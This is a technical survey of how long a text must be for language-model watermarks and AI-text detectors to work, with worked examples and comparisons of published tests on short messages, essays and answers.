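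The difference arises because most of the evidence in a predictable text is in a few tokens. When the model gives one token a 98% probability at every step, the expected tokens contain almost no evidence and the rare unexpected ones contain a lot. A good detector needs a text long enough to include an unexpected token, and that length grows like log(1/H)/H. Aaronson's test gives unexpected tokens high scores, but it adds them to the scores of all the expected tokens, whose random variation can hide them.

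Lattimore also proved a simpler minimum. A watermark that preserves the model's probabilities needs at least log(1/(4δ))/H tokens to keep both error rates below δ, because each token can provide no more evidence than its entropy H. Entropy therefore replaces the relative entropy D in the earlier minimum for unmarked text, so a detector with 80% power and a 1% false-positive rate needs at least 3.19/H tokens.

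The table applies all three results to a text in which every token is 98% certain.

| Watermark and detector | Growth factor at H = 0.1 | Tokens for 80% power at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel watermark, adding up −ln(1 − U) | 1/H² = 100 | about 1,600 |
| Best possible watermark, with a detector that knows the model and the prompt | log(1/H)/H = 23 | 78 |
| Simple minimum for any watermark that preserves the probabilities | 1/H = 10 | 33 |

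The figure of 78 tokens comes from an exact formula by Huang and colleagues. With 77 tokens or fewer, more than a fifth of all texts consist entirely of the expected tokens. A detector cannot reliably flag such a text as marked, because it would also flag the same words written by a person.

Lattimore tried to close the gap with a practical test that replaces the score −ln(1 − U) with 1/√(1 − U), up to a cap. If U is 0.9999, the score is 100 instead of 9.2, so a single unexpected token can outweigh the noise from hundreds of expected ones. When one alternative always has the same small probability, the required length then grows roughly like 1/H instead of 1/H². Lattimore also proved a lower limit on the length needed for any watermark whose detector works without access to the model, and the new test matches that limit up to logarithmic factors.

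Texts with the same average entropy can differ greatly in how hard they are to detect, so Lattimore's upper and lower limits don't use H. For all but the rarest tokens, they use the sum of √(p(1 − p)) over the possible tokens. If most tokens are fixed and a share β are even choices between two options, the required length grows like 1/β², and no detector without access to the model can do much better.

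Ordinary messages, which mix near-certain tokens with a few free choices, seem closer to this case than to a text where every token is 98% certain. The new test has no advantage on such messages, which may partly explain why Lattimore found it slightly worse than Aaronson's on real language data.

Knowing which tokens were free would help more. Lattimore suggests using a small language model to estimate this, so that the detector can give less weight to predictable tokens. In the message to Annie, ignoring the 16 fixed tokens would raise the share caught from 26% to about 42%.

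### Messages with too few possible versions

If the next token is certain, the software has to write it regardless of the watermark key. A text made up of such tokens is the same with or without a watermark, so no detector can find a mark in it at any length. Aaronson gives the example of a list of the first hundred prime numbers, which GPT would generate simply because it is so probable. The list is hundreds of tokens long, but a person who wrote it out would produce the same ones.

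The Gumbel watermark also disappears from any text if the provider sets the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and at zero the model always writes the most likely one. The green-list watermark survives because its boost can change which token is most likely.

Huang and colleagues' exact formula shows how quickly short messages approach this limit. A false-positive rate of 1% means that the detector may flag any given text under at most 1% of keys. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time. Each answer can add at most one percentage point to the true-positive rate, so the detector catches at most 2% of the replies.

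In general, each message the model might have sent can add at most its own probability or the false-positive rate, whichever is smaller, to the true-positive rate. The highest possible true-positive rate is the sum of these amounts. A detector can therefore catch 80% of watermarked messages at a 1% false-positive rate only if the model could have sent at least 80 different messages. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, that minimum rises to 80,000. The probabilities in this table are invented.

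| Message | Assumed versions | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answer to a factual question | 1, certain | 1% | 0.001% |
| A date | 3 formats, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% | 3% | 0.003% |
| A stock courtesy, such as thanks for a message | 20, equally likely | 20% | 0.02% |
| A free opinion about a film | 24 even choices, or about 17 million versions | 100% | 100% |

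The limits for the date and the courtesy do not depend on the number of tokens in the messages. A long, formulaic apology with 20 possible wordings is as hard to watermark as a short one with 20. The limit for the opinion assumes a detector that knows both the model and the prompt, and practical tests perform far below that limit. If the opinion is 40 tokens long, Aaronson's test catches 26%, the same as for the message to Annie.

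### Watermarks that outsiders cannot notice

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark distortion-free if it leaves every token's probability unchanged when averaged over the watermark's random numbers. A single draw of the Gumbel watermark meets this definition, but repeated draws can reveal the watermark. The random numbers depend only on the key and the last few tokens, so when the same words recur, the software favours the same continuation. A user who sends the same request twice gets the same reply. Kuditipudi and colleagues found the resulting repetition clearly noticeable for prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies.

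An alternative scheme uses a long secret sequence of random numbers and starts each reply at a random point in it. The detector has to search the whole sequence for that point, which gives human text more chances to match by luck. A longer sequence makes repetition rarer but requires somewhat more text for detection.

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) sets a stricter standard. It defines a watermark as undetectable if nobody without the key can tell the marked model from the original in any feasible amount of computing time, even after sending it many prompts of their choice. The paper's scheme converts tokens into bits, about 17 per token for GPT-4. It leaves the opening of each reply unmarked until that opening has accumulated λ bits of entropy, where λ is a security setting, and then uses the opening to seed the random numbers that mark the rest.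 Such openings hardly ever repeat, so the random numbers hardly ever do either.

To guarantee a false-positive rate below 1% on a message of 40 tokens, or 680 bits, the proof needs λ to be about 50. The message to Annie, with its 24 even choices, has only 24 bits of entropy and would end before the marking began. The proof guarantees detection only if the entropy of a reply of L bits exceeds about 5.8·λ·√L bits. For 680 bits, that threshold is about 7,500, more than ten times the entropy that 680 bits can contain on average. A sharper proof would lower the threshold, but the scheme would still leave the opening unmarked.

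Christ and colleagues also proved that every undetectable watermark must leave low-entropy replies unmarked. If a polite reply has 20 possible versions, an outsider can request it thousands of times from both the watermarked and the original model and compare how often each version appears. Any systematic mark would show up in the counts. The number of requests needed grows exponentially with the entropy of the reply, so only high-entropy replies can hide a mark.

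The requirements rise again if the watermark also has to survive editing. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) explain in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that earlier schemes of this kind needed many tokens whose entropy grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Their own scheme needs only one bit of entropy, equivalent to an even choice between two tokens, at a fixed share of positions. It tolerates random replacement of just under half the tokens, but this guarantee covers only sufficiently long stretches of text and does not extend to a 40-token message.

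Watermarks still tend not to be both provably undetectable and practical. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents one version of its scheme for practical use and another, theoretical one with a proof of undetectability.

### Trading quality for a stronger mark

A provider can avoid the limits on distortion-free watermarks by letting the watermark change what the model writes. In the extreme case, a green-list watermark bans red tokens altogether, so every token is green and 17 tokens are enough to meet the strictest threshold discussed above. But as Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out, "Barack" is nearly always followed by "Obama", and if "Obama" is on the red list, the model has to write something else.

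A finite boost makes such errors rarer. Suppose the model is 99% certain that "I'll make it up to" should continue with "you", but "you" is red and green words hold half of the remaining 1%. The chance of a different word, such as "them", rises from 1% to about 4% with a boost of 2, and to 43% with a boost of 5.

A stronger boost also has only a modest effect on the free choices, because it cannot help when both options are red. If the 16 fixed tokens in the message to Annie could not change, raising the boost from 2 to 5 would increase the share caught from 17% to only about 29%. If those tokens are instead 99% certain, most of the additional green tokens come from replacing them, and these replacements damage the message most.

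Longer texts allow a better tradeoff between detecting a watermark and preserving meaning. Fernandez and colleagues marked chatbot replies averaging about 150 scorable tokens and set the false-positive rate at 1 in 100,000. Raising the boost from 1 to 4 increased the share of replies caught from 2% to 88%, while a score for similarity in meaning to unmarked replies fell from 0.62 to 0.57.

The Gumbel watermark has no boost, but a provider can strengthen it by raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities and so increases the entropy. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.1 increased the share caught from 43% to 80% and lowered the similarity from 0.62 to 0.59. The watermark still follows the model's probabilities, so the quality falls because the higher temperature makes the model more random.

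Fernandez and colleagues also tested whether watermarked models still answered questions, solved mathematics problems and wrote code correctly. With a weak boost of 1, the average score fell from 20.5 to 19.1 for a model with seven billion parameters and from 32.6 to 32.1 for one with 30 billion. The Gumbel watermark barely changed either model's score.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues strengthened the green-list watermark with very little loss of fluency. Their software follows eight candidate continuations at once and keeps those that are both probable and rich in green tokens. With a boost of 2 and a quarter of the vocabulary green, the average z passed 5 after 35 tokens. The method takes more computing and still depends on the text having several good continuations.

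### Where the formulas mislead

The entropy formulas describe how the required length grows but leave out constants that can be large. At a false-positive rate of 1% and an entropy of 0.1, log(1/δ)/H² is about 460, but the calculation above gave about 1,600 tokens for the same test. One step in Lattimore's proof uses a constant of 1/240, which is enough to establish a growth rate but useless for setting a minimum length. For a short message, it is safer to calculate the error rates directly, as in the examples with 24 choices.

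The normal approximation behind the z-score is also unreliable for short texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate their method with a 36-token passage in which 28 tokens are green. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, only nine would be expected by chance. They put the probability of this result occurring by chance at 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the exact binomial probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, nearly 800 times higher. Either figure is strong evidence of a watermark, but the error matters near the threshold. For a 40-token message with the same share of green vocabulary, a threshold of z = 4 gives a false-positive rate of about 17 in 100,000 instead of the nominal 3 in 100,000.

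Fernandez and colleagues replace the normal curve with exact formulas, using the binomial distribution for the green-list watermark and the gamma distribution for the Gumbel watermark. These formulas assume that every token gets fresh random numbers, but in practice the numbers repeat when the words do. Suppose the software hashes only the previous token and someone types "ha" 18 times. The 17 tokens after the first all get the same color, so with half of all keys, this person's text scores 17 green tokens out of 17.

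Other repetitive text causes the same problem. Fernandez and colleagues ran the tests on 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten different keys, and the standard z-test flagged far more of them than the theory predicted. One unmarked text with many repeated line breaks got a score that, in theory, only one unmarked text in 10²¹ should reach. The false-positive rates matched the theory in nearly every setting once the detector used the exact formulas and counted each combination of token and preceding context only once. Counting repeats only once protects people who repeat themselves, but it also leaves the detector less text to use, since the 18 "ha"s count as a single token of evidence.

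## Watermark tests on short text

Researchers have tested watermarks on passages as short as 20 tokens. Results range from perfect detection at 20 tokens to little better than guessing at 100. Most of the difference comes from how much the watermarked models' word choices could vary. Word choice usually varies less in models trained as chatbots than in the older models on which watermarks first worked well.

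### Quotes of about 20 tokens

Uchendu (2026) compared watermark detectors with detectors that need no watermark in *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models*. Six sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, each generated 1,066 motivational quotes and 1,035 stories. They generated each text once without a watermark and once with each of six watermarks, most of them variants of the green-list design.

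The quotes from the five larger models averaged 14 to 29 words, or about 18 to 39 tokens. Nearly every watermark detector caught fewer than 10% of the marked quotes, but the detectors usually caught over 90% of the marked stories, which averaged 433 to 576 words. One design, UPV, caught about 60% of the smallest model's quotes, probably in part because those quotes averaged 76 words. UPV did worse on the larger models' shorter quotes.

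Watermarks are hard to detect in quotes. Uchendu does not state the sampling temperature or the detectors' thresholds, but if half the vocabulary is green and the threshold is a z-score of 4, a 20-token quote needs 19 green tokens. The models also had little freedom in their wording, and memorised quotes carry no watermark. When asked for a quote about embracing change, one model wrote "A journey of a thousand miles begins with a single step" with a green-list watermark, and the same proverb word for word with a different watermark.

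MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged 86–98% of the quotes, and Binoculars flagged 55–80%. Uchendu concluded that such detectors are better than watermarks for short text. The evidence is weak because the test included no human writing, so a detector that flagged every short text as machine-written would have scored 100%. One of the watermark detectors also flagged every unmarked story in a check on three of the models, so its high catch rate on marked stories doesn't show that it can detect the watermark.

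### Answers of 100 tokens

Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, compared watermarked text with human writing. They had Gemma-7B-instruct, a small Google chat model, respond at a temperature of 1 to 5,233 requests for ideas, explanations, summaries and other text. They then tested whether a detector could tell the first 100 tokens of each response from a person's answer to the same request.

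Bahri and Wieting also built hybrid detectors, which combine a watermark score with a score from a detector that needs no watermark. The simplest hybrid, a cascade, flags a text if the watermark score is high and otherwise runs the second detector. Checking for a watermark takes little computing, so for the stronger watermarks the cascade used roughly 20–40% less computing than running the second detector on every text.

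A logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each score, was more accurate than the cascade. The table shows its results with a classifier that Bahri and Wieting trained to recognise Gemma's unmarked answers. Accuracy is the average of the share of machine answers caught and the share of human answers passed, so guessing scores 50%.

| Watermark | Watermark alone | Watermark and classifier |
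|---|---|---|
| Green-list, boost of 0.5 | 58.0% | 96.2% |
| Green-list, boost of 2 | 80.6% | 96.7% |
| Green-list, boost of 3 | 90.2% | 98.2% |
| Gumbel | 90.4% | 98.3% |
| Long secret sequence of random numbers | 61.0% | 96.0% |

The classifier alone scored between 82% and 88%. It helped most where the watermark was weakest, because its accuracy hardly depended on the entropy of the answers. On the 20% of requests that left Gemma the least freedom, adding the classifier raised accuracy from 75% to over 95%.

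Some of the gain probably did not come from the watermark. If the two scores were independent and normally distributed, adding a watermark with 58% accuracy to a classifier with 86% accuracy would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the observed rise was ten points. The most likely explanation is that Bahri and Wieting set the classifier's threshold on a different collection of questions, so it suited the test questions less well, and the regression happened to correct this.

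A hybrid's false-positive rate also can't be calculated from theory, as a watermark's can, because the provider has to measure the classifier's rate on human samples. The thresholds in these tests were set for the best accuracy, which counts false positives and false negatives equally. If the errors were evenly split, 98.3% accuracy would mean wrongly flagging 17 human writers in every 1,000.

Bahri and Wieting also used shortened texts rather than naturally short ones. They made every answer run to at least 250 tokens, then cut it to lengths from 25 to 250 tokens. Watermark detection accuracy rose sharply with length. The classifier did well even on the shortest passages, probably because its training examples included shortened texts.

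### How SynthID-Text works

SynthID-Text is Google DeepMind's watermark, which the company described in the journal *Nature* in 2024. Like the Gumbel watermark, it can leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average and use the key only to steer the random draw. It does this with a knockout tournament, which Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain. In a simple version, the software takes three steps before each new token:

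1. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, for example two for a one-round tournament or eight for three rounds. The same token can enter more than once.
2. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate token a g-value, such as 0 or 1, for every round.
3. It pairs the candidates off. In each pair the one with the higher g-value goes through, a random draw breaks ties, and the software writes the final winner.

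The detector recomputes the g-values with the same key and averages them over the text. Suppose the model is choosing evenly between "soup" and "salad" in a one-round tournament. Half the time both candidates are the same word, so the key doesn't affect the choice and the winner's g-value averages 0.5. When the candidates differ, at least one has a g-value of 1 in three cases out of four, and that word wins, so the average is 0.75. The winners' overall average g-value is therefore 0.625, compared with 0.5 in human text.

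Each additional round adds evidence, but less than the one before, because earlier rounds have already narrowed the choice. A provider can also run the tournament in a stronger setting that does change the model's probabilities.

### SynthID-Text at 200 and 400 tokens

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight chat models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered 500 open-ended questions with the watermark set to preserve probabilities. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector identified 39% of 200-token passages from each model. At 400 tokens, the longest length with a reported detection rate, it identified 59% of Gemma's passages and 56% of Llama's.

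Doubling the length helped less than the averaging formula predicts. If every passage had the same per-token separation, a detector that caught 39% at 200 tokens would catch about 72% at 400. The answers probably varied too much in per-token separation for this prediction to hold. A watermark is easy to detect early in an answer where many tokens had plausible alternatives, but it stays hard to detect in an answer made of near-certain tokens, even at twice the length.

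Watermark detection in code was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.55 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

Two features of the test affect how far these rates apply elsewhere. The detector took a plain average of the g-values, but the public software also includes a trained detector, which may do better. Nemecek and colleagues set the threshold using the models' unmarked answers rather than human writing. This matters less for watermark detectors than for other detectors, because neither kind of text was written with the watermark key.

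### What the providers mark and report

Three large providers now mark text. None gives a minimum length for detection, though OpenAI comes closest. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's figures for its watermark, textGrain. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, with substantially lower rates for mathematics.

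These figures are about twice as high as those for SynthID-Text at 200 tokens, but the comparison is not fair because the models and questions were different. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other watermarks it tried, including SynthID-Text.

Neither test covered anything as short as a text message, but the averaging formula, fitted to the 200-token results, gives a rough estimate. At 40 tokens, the length of the message to Annie, it predicts that textGrain would catch about 18% of marked messages and the public version of SynthID-Text about 8%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since some messages leave far more freedom in word choice than the average, but they would still be well below half.

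OpenAI announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and that business customers using its API could turn on the watermark anywhere. According to Rijo, only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The company says detection does not work well on small samples and the mark is sparser in factual text. It lists the marked products in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, and the mark covers all text from supported models worldwide. A two-word reply therefore goes through the same marking process as an essay, even though no detector could find the mark in it. With some older models, the mark may fail if a customer changes the temperature from its default. Anthropic offers its detector only to eligible organisations,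 such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers.

Google has watermarked text in its Gemini consumer products since 2024. In a thread on its developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the company first said that text from the Gemini API carries no watermark, then corrected this in a later reply. It also confirmed there that the public has no tool for checking such text.

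Outsiders cannot measure how well Google's and Anthropic's watermarks work on short messages. Tests on open-weight models show what SynthID-Text can do, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the two companies knows which settings they use. A stronger setting would lower the length needed for detection, and a rule that switches the watermark off for predictable tokens would leave some text unmarked.

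### Why the token counts disagree

Tests of the watermark that uses a long secret sequence of random numbers have produced very different results. In *Watermark under Fire* (2024), the detector caught 100% of 20-token passages at a false-positive rate of 1%. In Bahri and Wieting's test, it was only 61% accurate at 100 tokens.

The main reason is probably the model. *Watermark under Fire* used OPT-1.3B, an older model trained only to predict text, with passages from web pages. Such a model has many plausible ways to continue a web page. Gemma was further trained to follow instructions, which tends to concentrate probability on fewer words. Bahri and Wieting also made the task harder by using human answers to the same questions, which share more phrases with the machine answers than random web text does.

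The early successes of watermarking came mostly from models without instruction training, such as OPT. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024) described the green-list watermark as extremely accurate on unedited passages of 50 tokens or more. Their main tests used LLaMA-7B, which also had no instruction training, to continue web text at a temperature of 0.7, and the AUROC was above 0.999 at 200 tokens. Their 2023 paper reported strong detection after 35 tokens, also using a model that continued news articles.

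| Study | Model | Text | False-positive rate | Unedited text detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2024) | LLaMA-7B, temperature 0.7 | Continued web pages | All rates (AUROC) | AUROC above 0.999 at 200 tokens |
| *Watermark under Fire* | OPT-1.3B | Web pages | 1% | About 50–100% at 20 tokens, nearly 100% above 100 for most watermarks |
| Bahri and Wieting | Gemma-7B-instruct, temperature 1 | Answers to requests | Not fixed | 58–90% accuracy at 100 tokens |
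| Nemecek and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Answers to open questions | 1% | 39% at 200 tokens, 56–59% at 400 |
| OpenAI, reported by Rijo | OpenAI models | Psychology | 1% | 80% at 200 tokens, 95% at 400 |
| Uchendu | Qwen2.5, six sizes | Quotes and stories | Not stated | Mostly under 10% at about 20 tokens, over 90% at about 600 |

Even with the same model, the accuracy of watermark detection depends on the subject. Bahri and Wieting contrast the question "Where is Mount Whitney?", which has essentially one answer, with a request for a dreamy haiku about a Californian trail, which has a great many. In their tests, detection was about ten percentage points less accurate on the fifth of requests with the least entropy than on the fifth with the most. A benchmark of creative prompts will therefore underestimate the minimum length needed to detect a watermark when people ask a chatbot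 for facts or directions.

A higher temperature also makes a watermark easier to detect, as Fernandez and colleagues found with the Gumbel watermark. A detection rate measured at a temperature of 1 is therefore too high for a product that runs at 0.7.

Whoever applies a watermark also chooses its strength. In Bahri and Wieting's tests, raising the green-list boost from 0.5 to 3 turned a nearly useless watermark into a good one. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) studied a test designed for third parties. At 100 tokens, the test's AUROC was already above 0.95 for the strong green-list watermarks. For watermarks designed to disturb the text less, AUROC depended much more on length between 100 and 300 tokens.

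The choice of false-positive rate can affect the detection rate as much as the watermark does. By the averaging formula, a detector that catches 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 53% at 0.1% and about 14% at 0.001%. Many papers report AUROC or accuracy instead of the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which makes detectors look better.

A low false-positive rate on short text can mean that the detector rarely flags anything. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) tested lengths from 20 to 1,000 tokens. On the shortest texts, the detector labelled almost everything as unmarked, so its false-positive rate was close to zero and its accuracy close to 50%. It began to recognise marked text above 50 tokens and performed well on texts longer than 200. Uchendu's detectors similarly labelled every unmarked quote and nearly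 every marked one as unmarked.

### How editing raises the required length

All these rates are for text exactly as the model wrote it. When someone edits a marked text, some tokens lose their mark, and the remaining ones have to provide all the evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a formula for the number of tokens a green-list detector needs on average:

> T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

Here γ is the green share of the vocabulary, z is the detection threshold, and ε is the fractional excess of green tokens over the number expected by chance. If γ is 0.25, z is 4, and half the tokens in a text are green, then ε is 1 and detection requires 48 tokens. Detection requires 192 tokens if editing halves the excess, and 768 if only a quarter of the excess remains.

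Changing one word usually removes more evidence than that word contributed, because the scores of the next one or several tokens depend on it and become random too.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked answers while keeping the meaning and length, and offered prizes to those who best removed the watermark. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark in the rewritten text at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Paraphrasing by language models was less effective at removing the watermark, lowering the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of about 200 tokens and by less than 0.1 for originals of 600 tokens.

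Watermark detection did worse in more recent studies. Bahri and Wieting found that it was close to guessing after a newer language model paraphrased the text. Their watermarks used more of the preceding words to set the random numbers, which makes the watermark more fragile. Rijo reports that detection fell to 17% for textGrain when a quarter of the words changed. Ordinary polishing of a short message could easily change that many.

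Longer text usually restores some of the detection lost to editing. *DHMark* (2026) describes a watermark that anyone can check with a public key. At 500 tokens, its detector found the mark in every unedited text but in only 80% of texts from which random words had been deleted. For texts with deletions, the rate rose to 100% at 1,000 tokens but fell to 90% at 3,000.

Copying a watermarked passage into a longer human text also dilutes the evidence. If a detector averages over the whole document and a quarter of the tokens are marked, the excess of green tokens falls to a quarter and the required length rises sixteenfold. A detector can avoid much of this by searching for the passage with the strongest mark. *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (2024) tested this on 3,000-token texts that each contained a 300-token marked passage. Testing the whole text found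 the mark at most 4% of the time, while searching its segments found it 72–100% of the time, depending on the false-positive rate allowed.

The drawback of the search is that the threshold has to rise to allow for chance matches among the many segments. The detection rate also depends on the test used. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared several tests on documents partly marked with SynthID-Text. Averaged over 20 combinations of document length and temperature, one test found a mark in 56% of documents and another in 83%.

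A search cannot help when the marked part is only a few words long. Anthropic gives the example of a person who asks Claude to correct only the grammar and punctuation of a text. The mark can then appear only in the corrections, and there may be too few of them to detect it. A message as short as the one to Annie might have just one or two corrections.

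## Detectors that need no watermark, tested on short text

Zero-shot detectors and trained classifiers need only the text of a message, not a watermark key. Recent tests of them on short text gave much better results than the watermark tests, and one commercial detector misclassified fewer than 2% of passages under 50 words. But the results depend heavily on the source of the passages, and most are a poor guide to accuracy on text messages.

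### Three scores built from probabilities

The simplest zero-shot score is the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probabilities that a language model gives the tokens:

> log-likelihood = (1/n) · Σ ln p(token, given the preceding tokens)

A higher average means more predictable text, which suggests a machine wrote it. But genre and topic also affect predictability. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed the score with Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The AUROC was 0.89 on Yelp reviews but only 0.58 on news.

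Better scores compare the text with what a model might have written in its place. DetectGPT makes many small rewrites of a passage and checks whether they are less probable than the original. Rewriting machine text usually lowers its probability, while rewriting human text may lower or raise it. Fast-DetectGPT leaves the passage as it is and samples alternatives for each token from the model's predictions at that point. This makes it up to 340 times faster, as Gehring and Paaßen (2025) note in *Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts*. Its score is the conditional probability curvature:

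> curvature = (ln p(text) − average ln p of the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

Suppose that in the message to Annie the scoring model gives "soup" a probability of 60% and "salad" 40%. A word sampled from these predictions has an average log-probability of 0.6·ln(0.6) + 0.4·ln(0.4), or −0.67. "Soup" has a log-probability of −0.51, 0.16 above the average, and "salad" has −0.92, 0.24 below it. The "you" at the end is nearly certain, so a word sampled in its place would nearly always be "you" as well, and it adds almost nothing to the score.

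The detector adds up these differences before dividing by the standard deviation. If machine tokens keep the same average surplus, the sum grows in proportion to the length, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. A 40-token message therefore gets less than half the curvature of a 200-token passage from the same model. A threshold that works on long passages will miss many short machine-written ones.

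Binoculars uses two related models. It divides one model's average surprise at the actual text by its average surprise at the other model's predictions, where surprise is −ln p:

> Binoculars score = surprise at the text / surprise at the other model's predictions

A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. Suppose a chatbot writes about an odd subject at a user's request, and the average surprise is 4 nats. The text would look human by log-likelihood alone. But if the second model's predictions in that context are also surprising, averaging 5 nats, the ratio is 0.8, which would suggest a machine. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.97 on Yelp reviews and 0.87 on news in the tests by Quaremba and colleagues.

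Log-likelihood, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars scores all get noisier as the number of tokens falls. The opening words of a text are hard to predict, which distorts log-likelihood most because Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use baselines that shift with those words.

### What a trained classifier learns

A trained classifier learns from examples labelled as human-written or AI-generated instead of applying a fixed formula. Developers often start from RoBERTa, a small language model built for reading text, and adjust it until its output separates the two groups. The classifier can use any regularity in the examples, including favourite phrases, punctuation and spelling mistakes. It can also use differences in topic or formatting that have nothing to do with who wrote the text.

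Some of these regularities are too rare to help with a short message. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on features that a person can inspect, such as sentence length and the number of grammatical mistakes. In a collection of essays, news and fiction, human texts had about 2.0 mistakes per 100 words and machine texts about 1.1. Over 700 words, the difference is useful, with about 14 mistakes in a human text and 8 in a machine text.

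A 30-word message would average 0.6 mistakes if a person wrote it and 0.3 if a machine did. If mistakes occur independently, about 54% of human messages and 72% of machine messages contain none, so the absence of mistakes is very weak evidence that a machine wrote the message.

A classifier that uses the words themselves can do better, because one phrase that machines overuse may be enough to identify a message as AI-generated. This is the rare giveaway from the earlier calculation, and it helps only with messages that contain such a phrase.

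### Essays cut to 50 words

Gehring and Paaßen tested how length affects detection by shortening essays. They collected 916 essays that students had written for an online English forum, American schools and British universities, and had GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B write essays on the same assignments. They then compared essays written entirely by students with essays that a model had written from the assignment alone, cutting both kinds to at most 250, 200, 150, 100 and 50 words, always at the end of a sentence.

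| Detector | Type | AUROC at about 300 words | Effect of shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 0.98 | Better than the classifiers above 100 words, steep fall at 50 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 0.98 | Better than the classifiers above 100 words, steep fall at 50 |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 0.95 | Smallest loss, best of the four at 50 words |
| Ghostbuster | Trained classifier | 0.94 | Noticeable loss below 250 words |

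Fifty words are about 67 tokens, almost a full post on X. The ranking fits how the detectors work. The zero-shot scores average over tokens, so they become less accurate with fewer tokens, while RoBERTa can recognise a telling phrase. RoBERTa was also trained on a different essay collection from the one used to test it, so it had not simply memorised the assignments. Ghostbuster combines probabilities from several weak language models using weights learned from whole documents, which probably explains why its accuracy fell first.

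This is good evidence about the effect of length, because shortening an essay leaves its author and subject unchanged. It is weaker evidence about messages, because the first 50 words of an essay are still formal prose on a set question, and few people text in that style.

The AUROC also does not show how the detectors perform when false accusations have to be rare. Wu and colleagues measured the share of machine texts that detectors caught at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The figures below are for full-length texts, averaged over six language models.

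| Score | Essays caught | News articles caught |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 18% | 50% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 13% | 40% |
| Binoculars | 76% | 72% |

Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.98 in one study of essays, but in another it caught about one in eight AI-generated essays at a strict threshold. The studies used different essays and language models, so the threshold does not explain the whole difference in results.

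Gehring and Paaßen also found that performance fell steeply when they limited the false-positive rate to less than 10%. In this test, they counted student essays as human-written even if a model had corrected or rewritten them. RoBERTa's performance dropped sharply even at a limit of 35%. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a threshold strict enough to remove the false positives also misses most of the machine-written essays.

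### Commercial detectors under 50 words

The best published results on very short passages come from Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, along with an open RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 output. The 1,992 human passages all predated 2020 and came from news, blogs, novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. For each human passage, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote one of similar length on the same topic.

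About 160 of the human passages had fewer than 50 words. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages this short, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this part of the analysis. The table combines their results across genres and models.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 38% | 24% |

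The table shows that an old classifier can do badly on new models, while a current one can do well on passages of fewer than 67 tokens. Pangram's result is far better than the averaging formula predicts for a detector with a typical per-token separation, so some short texts must contain much stronger evidence than the formula assumes.

The test was easier than real use, though. Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they tested the detectors on, separately for each genre. For Pangram, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A platform that sets one threshold in advance for all kinds of posts cannot tune it this way. The sample is also small, so even a detector that flagged none of 160 human passages could have an underlying false-positive rate of almost 2%.

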